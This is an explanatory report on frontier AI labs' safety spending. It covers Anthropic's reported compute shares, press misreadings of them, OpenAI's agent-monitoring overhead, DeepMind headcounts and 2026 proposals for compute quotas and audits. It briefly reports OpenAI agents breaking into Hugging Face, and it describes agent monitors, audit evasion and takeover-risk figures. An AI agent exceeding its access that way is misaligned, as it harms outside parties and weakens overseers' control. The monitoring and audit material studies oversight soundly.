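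Jan Brauner, one of the paper's authors, saw little change by the time the *Science* version came out. He said the AI world was focused on capabilities, with safety and ethics "an afterthought", according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024). A month later Hinton said that no company was using anywhere near 20 to 30 percent of its compute for safety. When CBS News asked the labs mentioned in its 2025 report what share they devoted to safety, none gave a number.

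Journalists tend to quote Hinton's own estimates. In April 2026 he said that "maybe one percent" of work on AI goes into making it safer, and called this "crazy", according to Malay Mail's *‘Like a car with no steering wheel’* (2026). This is a guess about the whole field, and the similar figure he gave the senators was about people. Neither describes how a particular lab spends its research budget, so they can't show how far any company is from a third.

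OpenAI's pledge and the share Anthropic has reported also don't show whether either company has met the 2023 demand, because both figures are shares of compute. To check, an outsider would need each company's whole AI research budget, including salaries, and a list of the projects it counts as safety.

Hinton had little faith that any company would choose safety over profit on its own, but he thought a rule that applied to all of them might be feasible, because "it would be equally difficult for all of them". In February 2026 he knew of no strong AI regulations anywhere, and said that a country with rules puts itself at a disadvantage against a country without them. He hoped that Europe and Canada could avoid this disadvantage by refusing to admit chatbots that hadn't passed certain tests, since companies want to sell the same product everywhere. That could work for testing, but a spending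 rule would be much harder to enforce this way, because a government can keep an untested chatbot out of its market more easily than it can inspect how a foreign company divides its research budget.

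## What share of its compute does Anthropic say it spends on safety?

Anthropic said on 17 September 2026 that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development in one sample week, 13 to 20 July, went to safety work. Within the research that AI carried out, the share was about 12 percent. None of the labs that CBS News questioned in 2025 would say what share of their resources went to safety.

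Five days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading labs to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the public three ways to follow what happens inside a lab: how much of the research AI does, how well the lab oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic expects its own numbers to change if the labs agree to slow down. It included compute partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

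### What the 6 percent counts

The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so the total excludes the chips used to process customers' requests. Safety work includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

Anthropic counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work, according to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called its figures conservative for this reason. If, for example, a tenth of research compute served both purposes equally, and Anthropic had credited half of it to safety, the share would have been 11 percent instead of 6. Anthropic's rule would still have been defensible, since a lab that wanted a flattering number could have counted the whole tenth as safety and reported 16 percent.

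The rule is conservative only about ties, though, since a project that mostly serves safety presumably counts as safety in full. If a lab ran two projects of 10 units each, and 60 percent of each project's benefit was to safety, it would record 20 units of safety work for 12 units' worth of benefit. The Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) describes a stricter rule in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), which excludes any work that improves both safety and capability. Under that rule, the same lab would record no safety work. Soni's wording is more specific and so probably closer to what Anthropic did, but an outsider would need the list of projects to know how much either rule matters.

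Anthropic also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, IT之家 reports. The newest versions add only about 1 percent to the compute needed to serve a model. If Anthropic also left out monitoring of AI agents, that could be a bigger omission. In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. One monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. Another reviews the records afterwards and flags some 100,000 a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. OpenAI put the overhead of its own agent monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored, so this kind of safety work can take substantial compute.

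Anthropic's other caveat is that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, and that some of it depends more on human expertise than on chips. A company that uses 6 percent of its compute for safety could therefore have a much larger share of its researchers working on it. The caveat is reasonable, but it doesn't show that 6 percent was enough, and we can't tell from a usage figure whether Anthropic's safety researchers asked for more compute than they got.

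### What the 12 percent means

The 12 percent figure also measures safety work, but as a share of a smaller total. Anthropic rates AI's role in each research task on a six-step scale from Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest step, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. To produce these ratings, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, had Claude study how staff and AI carried them out, and had a separate copy of Claude grade the result.

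The 26 percent measures work, not compute, and comes from a different month, so it doesn't show how much compute AI-led research used. If the 12 percent applies to part of the compute behind the 6 percent, AI-led research used at most about half of research compute, because 12 percent of half equals 6 percent of the total. The table shows what share of the remaining research compute would have gone to safety under different assumptions.

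| AI-led research, as a share of research compute | Safety's share of AI-led research | Safety's share of all other research |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 12% | 4% |
| 40% | 12% | 2% |
| 50% | 12% | 0% |

So safety's share of AI-led research was at least twice its share of the rest. One possible reason is that the largest training runs, which are capability work, fall outside the AI-led part. Another is that AI replaces labour with compute. A safety researcher who spends a week reading transcripts uses almost no chips, but Claude uses many when it takes over the job. Capability research already used many chips, so the same change adds proportionally less to its compute use. If this second reason explains the gap, safety's share of compute could rise over the next few years without any increase in safety research.

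This change is already well under way at Anthropic. According to Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, the company's internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding shares, in April 2026. These prices overstate what that use costs Anthropic because they include a large profit margin, but the direction is clear enough.

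### How the press misread it

Soni, Infobae, IT之家 and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* all presented the second figure as safety's share of the research carried out by AI. Two other outlets described it differently.

In Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary reports that between 6 and 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources go to "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. But 6 percent is the share for all the research and 12 percent is the share for one part of it, so the average can't be higher than 6 percent, though the wording suggests it lies between the two. Both figures are also shares of research compute, not of the company's total compute, which is much larger. And "monitoring" is the wrong name for what Anthropic measured. Its post measures oversight of agents separately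 from compute allocation, and the compute figures cover research such as alignment and interpretability but omit the classifiers that do much of the screening.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) makes the other mistake by reporting that AI-driven research used 12 percent of research compute. Anyone relying on it would conclude that AI-led research was a fairly small part of the total, and would miss the finding that safety gets a larger share of AI-led research than of research compute overall. The four outlets that agree all worked from the same post, so their agreement is evidence of what Anthropic wrote, not that its measurements were right.

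### What 6 percent might be in dollars

On 26 October Anthropic filed a prospectus, the document that sets out a company's finances before it sells shares to the public. Companies are legally liable for material misstatements in a prospectus, so its totals are more reliable than a figure in a blog post. The breakdown below comes from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its figures for free access and research are estimates. The research figure is what remains after subtracting the other two, so it is a minimum if the free-access estimate is a maximum.

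| Anthropic's compute, first half of 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | 2.38 | 27% |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.64 | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 5.93 | 66% |
| Total | 8.95 | 100% |

If 6 percent of the $5.93 billion went to safety, that was about $0.36 billion in six months, or 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute. This estimate combines figures from two separate documents, doesn't come from the company's accounts, and could be wrong for several reasons.

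The sample week came after the first half of 2026, which ended on 30 June, and Anthropic was changing quickly. Its internal use of Claude, measured at list prices, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. If AI-led research took a quarter of research compute in July, 4 percent of the compute for other research went to safety. If AI led almost no research for most of the first half and the same 4 percent applied, safety's compute for the half comes to $0.24 billion. Even without such a trend, a single week can mislead, because a big training run would make safety's share look small in the weeks it ran and larger in the weeks before and after.

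The 6 percent may also apply to a smaller total than Tom's Hardware's $5.93 billion. That figure includes all internal use of Claude at Anthropic, including by its sales and operations teams, while the 6 percent is a share of AI research and development, which may leave those teams out. If a tenth of the $5.93 billion paid for sales and operations work, safety got 6 percent of the rest, or $0.32 billion.

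Safety's share of compute also depends on whether it is measured in computing power or dollars. Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and pays more per unit for capacity it rents at short notice. The two shares would be equal only if safety researchers used the same mix of chips as everyone else. If a lab gave its safety team older chips, as OpenAI reportedly did, safety's share of the bill would be smaller than its share of the chips. Nothing suggests that Anthropic does this.

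| Assumption | Safety compute in the half-year | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of $5.93 billion | $0.36 billion | 4.0% |
| Free access cost nothing, so research cost $6.57 billion | $0.39 billion | 4.4% |
| A tenth of the $5.93 billion wasn't research | $0.32 billion | 3.6% |
| Safety's share of research was 4% | $0.24 billion | 2.7% |
| Safety gets half of dual-purpose work, at a tenth of research compute | $0.65 billion | 7.3% |
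| Classifiers included, at 1% of the cost of serving paying customers | $0.38 billion | 4.2% |

How dual-purpose work is counted makes the biggest difference, though the figure of a tenth is invented for illustration. Most plausible corrections put safety at between 3 and 7 percent of Anthropic's compute. None of the corrections includes salaries.

The bill may also understate what safety compute costs the company. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had, so it couldn't earn money from chips it used for safety research. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve customers, or $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving compute. At that rate, $0.36 billion of compute could have brought in around $2.4 billion. This is probably too high, because an additional customer usually brings in less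 than the average one, and because compute moved to safety from capability research wouldn't have been earning revenue anyway. It is still a better guide than the chip bill to what a lab gives up in the short run when it moves compute from customers to safety.

Safety spending can grow very fast while its percentage stays stable. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's training, research and internal use cost at least $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025, so 6 percent would have been about $70 million then, a fifth of the 2026 amount. The company has since signed far larger contracts. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once all their capacity has arrived, and 4 percent of that is about $4 billion.

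### What the prospectus adds, and who has checked

Tom's Hardware's breakdown of the filing doesn't list safety separately, and Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. It describes its compute as a single resource that all its work shares. In an amended version of the filing, which Rai covered on 3 November, the company acknowledged that using AI to build more capable AI could pose a considerable safety risk, and said that its "investments in safety techniques" would let it manage this. It gave no figure for those investments.

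A prospectus may be the wrong place to look for a safety spending figure. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the filing at length in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) and concluded that the company was "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety". A company has a reason to make its safety spending look modest when it is about to sell shares, and generous when it is addressing the public during a debate about slowing AI. Anthropic called its September figures conservative, but that doesn't settle which pressure was stronger, and the missing amount in the prospectus isn't evidence that the spending is small.

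Soni reported that Anthropic would publish the measurements regularly. No second safety share seems to have appeared by 25 October, when EconoTimes was still reporting the July week, although the amended prospectus updates some other internal figures to September, including the share of code that Claude writes. A series would be much more useful than one week's figure because it would show whether safety's share falls while Anthropic trains a large model, and whether it rises as Claude takes over more of the research. Anthropic would have to keep its rules for classifying work the same, or say when it changed them.

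Nobody outside the company appears to have verified the 6 or the 12 percent figure. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements like these. It has acknowledged that labs have no standard method for producing such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's own work carries risks.

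The closest outside check concerns AI's role in research. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent months inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up its work. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might hold this back, and METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. Outsiders can therefore get deep access to a frontier lab, but the lab still decides how much of their findings to make public.

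Checking the share of compute a company spends on safety would be harder than checking its total compute, because counting chips doesn't show what a researcher was trying to learn from an experiment. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs, including the chip hours, type of work, user, model and data. Auditors could then sort the log into capability research and everything else. They argue that a company determined to cheat could defeat a basic version, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If they mean 6 percent of a company's compute, the error would be larger than the estimate above for all of Anthropic's safety research.

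## What is known about safety spending at the other labs?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers don't appear to have published what share of their compute, money or staff goes to safety research, so there is no known figure from another frontier lab to compare with Anthropic's 6 percent. Some have disclosed the cost of a single safeguard, the growth of a team or the size of a grant. Any overall estimate has to be based on these disclosures or on counts of researchers and papers.

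### OpenAI since 2024

The last overall share OpenAI gave seems to be the "at least 20%" in Altman's post of August 2024, which included no record of spending. Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported the promise as "up to 20%", a maximum that a company could meet by spending nothing.

OpenAI has since published more about monitoring than about any other safety cost. Before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it mainly monitored its own staff's use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement learning runs, and left some other work with tools unmonitored. It widened the monitoring in August. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by 18 November the company was monitoring frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that used tools.

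The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute it monitors, so outsiders can't convert the roughly 20 percent overhead of this monitoring into a share of all the company's compute. A spokesperson also said that OpenAI wouldn't pass the cost on to customers and that it reflected internal research, so the August estimate may be wrong for the customer traffic that OpenAI has since begun monitoring. The table assumes that 20 percent applies everywhere.

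| Monitored inference, as a share of all the lab's compute | Monitoring, as a share of all the lab's compute |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 83% | 17% |

The last row shows the limit, a lab that only runs monitored models. It uses five sixths of its compute to run the models and one sixth to monitor them. At this overhead, monitoring alone could never take up 20 percent of a lab's current compute, which is the share Altman's post seems to describe.

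A lab's safety share also leaves out the cost of delay. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't put a number on either. Pausing other work can raise the safety share without any new safety research. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to its more secure systems first, while a significant number of other jobs stayed paused. If a lab normally uses 6 percent of its compute for safety and pauses half of everything else, safety's share of the compute still in use rises to 11 percent.

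Brockman said that OpenAI had paused 25 percent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and redirected engineers to securing its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The figure is a share of projects, which may differ greatly in size, and the sprint was temporary and focused on security. If the sprint lasted a month and the projects were equally large, it used about 2 percent of a year's production engineering labour.

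OpenAI has said only that it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research itself. It is also doing more of this work during ordinary training, which it described in September as moving safety work "deeper into the model lifecycle". On its most capable models, for example, it is improving the reward models, which score a model's behaviour during reinforcement learning, so that they catch more cheating and unsafe behaviour. Like RLHF, this work also improves the product, so even OpenAI might struggle to say how much of its cost was for safety.

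OpenAI has also kept reorganising the teams that worked on these problems. According to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company on a personal website, OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that it had disbanded its Mission Alignment team after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The site describes the team as the successor to Superalignment. The source is weak, and disbanding a team doesn't prove that spending fell, because its members may have continued the same work elsewhere in the company.

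### Google DeepMind

DeepMind's main group working on existential risk is its AGI Safety and Alignment Team. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by team members Shah and Farquhar (2026), covers nearly two years of the group's work but doesn't give the team's size or compute. It does help explain why a total for safety spending would be hard to produce. When Google first published its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that governs how it handles severe risks from its models, the team did much of the related work itself. "A huge number of teams across Google" now share that work.

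The team used to avoid working on the current priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed to have little in common with future risks. It now works with the Gemini teams on how the models are trained, partly because it thinks near-future versions of Gemini could end up driving AI research. Google could reasonably count this work as either safety or product development.

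Even people inside a lab may not know how its research is split between safety and capabilities. In an online discussion of the team's vacancies in early 2025, one member said that DeepMind did more capability research than AGI safety research, but that they didn't know the ratio and couldn't easily find out.

The team's job advertisement, *AGI safety and alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, described people as "by far our biggest resource bottleneck" and mentioned access to substantial amounts of compute. OpenAI's Superalignment researchers, by contrast, complained of too little compute. Recruiters have an obvious reason to stress how much a new employee would matter, but if the claim is right, a low share of compute would mean that the DeepMind team couldn't hire enough people to use more, not that it was short of compute.

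### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, don't appear to have published any figure for what they spend on AI safety research. Chinese scientists signed the 2023 international statement that asked leading developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, but no Chinese company seems to have reported how its own spending compares.

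If Meta or Google published a safety share, readers would need to know which part of the company it covered. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google had about 4 million H100-equivalent chips running at the end of 2025. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, and the rest goes to DeepMind and uses such as recommending videos. Epoch AI's best guess is that DeepMind uses slightly under half of the total, including the compute that serves its models to cloud customers. Meta owned about 2.3 million, not all of them yet running, and outside estimates for mid-2025 split its chips about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose adverts and posts.

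A fifth of OpenAI's estimated computing power at the end of 2023 was 20,600 chips. The table shows what share of each company's computing power the same number of chips would have been two years later.

| Company or division | H100-equivalent chips, end of 2025 | 20,600 chips as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.2% |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more | 2.1% or less |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 | 2.9 to 3.4% |
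| Google DeepMind | Slightly under 2 million | Just over 1% |
| All of Google | 4 million | 0.5% |
| Meta's frontier AI division | About 1.15 million | 1.8% |
| All of Meta | 2.3 million | 0.9% |

Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work and is least sure about DeepMind and Meta. For both companies, the share changes by a factor of about two depending on whether it is calculated for the division or the parent.

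xAI's total is better known, because most of its chips are in two data centres in Memphis, but the company doesn't use all of them. In 2026 it agreed to rent the older site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, along with part of the newer one. If xAI had used 6,500 chips out of 650,000 for safety, the share would have been 1 percent. Renting out 300,000 chips would have raised it to nearly 2 percent of what remained, with no change in the research.

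### Counting people instead

Staff are easier to count than chips, since researchers have job titles and often sign their papers. DeepMind's safety researchers wrote in August 2024 that their teams had grown by 39 percent the year before and by 37 percent so far that year, which together would make them 1.9 times as large. When a reader asked how many people that was, one of them said any number from 30 to 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. The top of that range is 1.7 times the bottom, so a change of definition could alter the count almost as much as nearly two years of growth.

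That count excluded people working on the safety of present-day models and on resistance to attacks. Google also had an AI responsibility team of about 90 people in DeepMind. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in August that Google was moving this team to its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbying and public policy work. An outside count of DeepMind's safety staff could have fallen by about 90 after the move even if everyone on the team kept the same job.

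If DeepMind had 2,000 technical staff, a number chosen only for illustration, 30 safety researchers would be 1.5 percent of them and 50 would be 2.5 percent. Adding the responsibility team to the 50 would give 140 people, or 7 percent. These are not estimates of DeepMind's real share, because the staff total is hypothetical and the headcounts come from different years. Most of the gap between 1.5 and 7 percent comes from whether the responsibility team is counted as safety staff. The definition could matter more at a company that runs social networks, where a safety headcount might include people who remove abusive posts.

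Headcounts also don't reflect changes in what staff can do. Some Google employees worried that the move would make the responsibility team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. Headcounts will measure less of the work as AI takes it over. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models.

### Counting papers and grading companies

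Anyone can calculate the share of a lab's published papers that concern safety. This requires a rule for sorting the papers, usually based on keywords, topics, readers' judgement or a trained classifier. Using that share to estimate how much of the lab's work concerns safety also requires assuming that what the lab publishes resembles what it does.

DeepMind's review gives good reasons to doubt that assumption. Most of the team's effort on amplified oversight, which aims to let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems, went into unpublished experiments with AI debate. Most of its work on safeguards was also unpublished, so the paper count would fall further below the real effort as the team moved from theory to products.

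Paper counts can also overstate a lab's safety output. Shah and Farquhar's team advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years. Counting these as DeepMind papers would inflate its safety output with work that other people did, and perhaps paid for, while excluding them would leave out the time the team spent advising. Sorting papers by topic is also difficult. The team helped write a paper on combining many AI tests into one approximate measure of overall capability, a method Epoch AI now uses for its capabilities index. A classifier would probably label the paper capabilities research, although its main purpose was to give warning if progress sped up.

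Papers also vary greatly in how much compute they need. DeepMind's theoretical work on how a judge in a debate can catch a dishonest argument made of many difficult steps may need almost none. A monitoring system that reads the output of every internal agent needs a lot but could produce one paper or none. A lab's share of safety papers can therefore be much higher or lower than its share of safety compute.

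Scorecards such as the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grade companies on their safety practices, so they measure conduct more than resources. For instance, Google could earn credit for its Frontier Safety Framework. The team says Google was the first company to include a section on misalignment in such a policy. Such a section costs little to write, but a policy can also lead to spending. Shah and Farquhar believe the framework got Google to start on safeguards well before it needed them. These included probes that read a model's internal activity, which were complicated to build into Google's products. A good grade is some evidence that a company takes risks seriously, but very weak evidence of how much it spends.

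### Money from outside the labs

Governments, charities and companies also pay for safety research at universities and nonprofits. The UK's AI Security Institute runs one of the larger dedicated funds, the Alignment Project. In February 2026 the fund had more than £27 million (about $34 million) and awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Projects typically receive between £50,000 and £1 million, and some may also get computing resources and expert advice.

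This is a single fund, so it gives only a minimum for outside funding. It is still small compared with the labs' spending. If Anthropic spent about $0.36 billion on safety compute in the first half of 2026, as the rough calculation from its prospectus suggests, the fund would have covered about 17 days of that spending.

Some of the outside money comes from the labs themselves, so adding the labs' safety budgets to the outside funds may count it twice. OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*), about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft also contributed. Epoch AI notes Brockman's testimony that OpenAI would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, or about $5.7 million an hour. At that rate, the donation equals roughly 80 minutes of OpenAI's compute spending.

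Labs provide tools as well as money. DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of tools for studying the inner workings of its open Gemma models, partly so that outsiders could do interpretability research. Google paid to develop the tools and other people's projects benefit, but neither the cost nor the benefit appears in a list of grants.

Money spent outside the labs can't always replace money spent inside them. DeepMind argued in a job advertisement that access to frontier models and large amounts of compute lets its team do safety research that would be hard to do elsewhere. OpenAI accepted that labs are well placed for such work, but argued for funding outsiders as well because they can try ideas that don't fit any company's plans. It wanted to support research that would matter if today's main methods stopped working on more capable systems. Such research could be cheap and still matter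 more than a lab's largest experiments, which a comparison of budgets would not show.

### Percentages that change as people copy them

Several widely repeated percentages come from misreadings of real ones. The Spanish technology site Xataka claimed in the headline of *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* that AI companies already devote 20 percent of their resources to alignment problems. Xataka corrects the headline in the article, explaining that the figure was OpenAI's monitoring overhead, not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers. People who saw only the headline would wrongly conclude that the whole industry had reached OpenAI's old target.

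Bloomberg's misreading of Anthropic's figures also appeared in Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, which reported that between 6 and 12 percent of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring". Anthropic never published that range. Scripps News may have copied the mistake or made it separately.

The claim that labs spend between 1 and 8 percent on safety has no clear origin. It may combine the New Yorker's 1 to 2 percent for OpenAI's Superalignment team with Anthropic's 6 percent, rounded up, but this is a guess. The first figure covers one team's compute in 2023 and 2024, and the second covers a week of research in 2026. Neither describes Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese company, so a range built from them would not show what labs in general spend.

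## What shares do the 2026 proposals to slow AI development ask for?

In 2026 several writers proposed quotas on how a lab divides all its compute, mainly to slow capability research. The chips taken from capability research would go to customers and safety research. The 2023 call for a third of research budgets did not limit how labs used the rest.

AI systems are doing a growing share of AI research. Once they do most of it, the number of chips running them will largely determine how fast the field moves, so a regulator who wants to slow it can start by limiting chips. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios'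 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Amodei's extra year or two

Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, but he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If a slowdown gave labs "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, he believed they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He would also use the time for interpretability, testing and "operational excellence", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

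His figure is close to two extra years, the most that Yudkowsky's 2017 rule requires, but Yudkowsky presented the rule as a minimum for a careful project. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he wrote that making the risk very small would take many years, even if AI helps with the research.

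Lifland was replying to Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which rejected a pause but proposed a legal speed limit, under which a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

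Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate how much time these steps would gain. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The postponed pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. These are the middle values of wide ranges, from a group that wants a longer slowdown. Even if the true delays were twice as long, the speed limit would gain less than the year Amodei hoped for.

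### 70 percent for customers and 25 for safety

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* appeared about a week after the employees' letter. Its best-known quotas would require each frontier company to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for training more capable models, running experiments and using AI to do capability research. The group gave the 70 and 25 percent figures as examples and didn't base them on an estimate of how much safety work is needed.

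The customers' share is meant to keep companies earning money while they build new models more slowly. The loophole is that a company could ask a friendly customer to generate training data and then buy it. Companies would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records of customers' use.

The safety quota, an idea inspired by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, would require companies to publish the code and results of research done with the quota's compute. The AI Futures Project chose this approach because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company could still use the compute for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. An auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published everything.

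A company that must publish its code won't want to run safety experiments on its production systems, so the research may become less relevant to them. The group would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask an auditor for more exceptions. The safety floor would start at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capabilities, and rise to 25 percent once the rules worked. Companies could also meet the quota by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits.

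The group wanted aggressive limits to begin roughly when a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone, which they call Automated Coder, range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, it recommended a trial with a safety floor of 5 to 20 percent.

The quotas were one of four options. The simplest was to require companies to use 100 percent of their compute to serve customers, which amounts to a pause. Another was to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. At the time, the group considered the remaining option ideal: a ceiling on risk, with outside assessors estimating each company's chance of causing a catastrophe.

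In the group's example of a risk ceiling, AI has a 75 percent chance of irreversibly taking over if development runs at full speed, and about 40 percent under the ceiling. With three frontier companies, the group put the limit at roughly 1 percent per company per month. At that limit, the total risk would be 42 percent over 18 months, but 60 percent if the slowdown stretched the period to 30 months. Unless the regulator lowered the monthly limit as development slowed, the extra time would add risk. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. By December the group had decided that such risk assessments were the wrong method for now, and Lifland defended caps on research compute instead.

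### How auditors would check the split

In a paper dated 17 November, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* with Lifland, worked out how to check compliance with such a cap. They illustrate the method with two invented companies, one developing AI at full speed and one slowing down.

| Use of compute | No slowdown | With a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 66% | 20% |
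| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | Part of the remaining 29% |
| Research that doesn't advance capabilities | 4% | Part of the remaining 29% |
| Idle chips | 7% | Part of the remaining 29% |

The 66 percent seems to include 2 percent that serves customers but also produces training data. At the company that slows down, safety research could get at most 29 percent. It would get 18 percent if idle chips and classifiers kept their old shares, or about 11 percent if the classifiers' share grew in line with the customers' share. The example therefore implies roughly 11 to 18 percent for safety, well below the AI Futures Project's 25 percent.

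This is only approximate, because Dean and Larsen don't use safety as a category. They count compute as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, so RLHF would count. Anthropic's rule for its 6 percent was looser, since it assigned work to capabilities only when the work advanced safety and capabilities equally. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, a lab could do a lot of useful safety work and still report a small share, but it would gain little by relabelling capability research that happens to make models safer.

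Each company would log the jobs its chips run. A research job's entry would identify the AI agent that started it and any jobs it started, so auditors could trace a training experiment back through a chain of agents to a person. The company would also keep the text of customers' requests unless a customer's contract forbids it, in which case auditors would have less to check. It would convert compute from different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Dean and Larsen admit that many jobs fall near the line between permitted and restricted. They think the line's exact position matters little as long as a company can't use permitted jobs to advance its capabilities much.

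The company would publish the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks, with an error estimate and short descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as not advancing capabilities. Bigger projects would be more likely to be chosen. If 10 percent of the compute classified this way really went to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If 2 percent did, the chance would be about 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled project from the company's own description.

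Dean and Larsen want companies to publish these figures first in the safety documents that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial filings, where a false statement can bring real liability. An outside auditor would verify the figures. Dean and Larsen worry most about companies that use chips outside the logged system and companies that misclassify capability research, partly because staff can gradually start doing both without anyone deciding to lie.

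They think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company allowed to use 20 percent for capability research could use 26 percent. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, its research would then be 14 percent faster than at 20 percent. The same error would matter more under the AI Futures Project's stricter quotas, where a company allowed 5 percent could use 11 percent and do research almost 50 percent faster.

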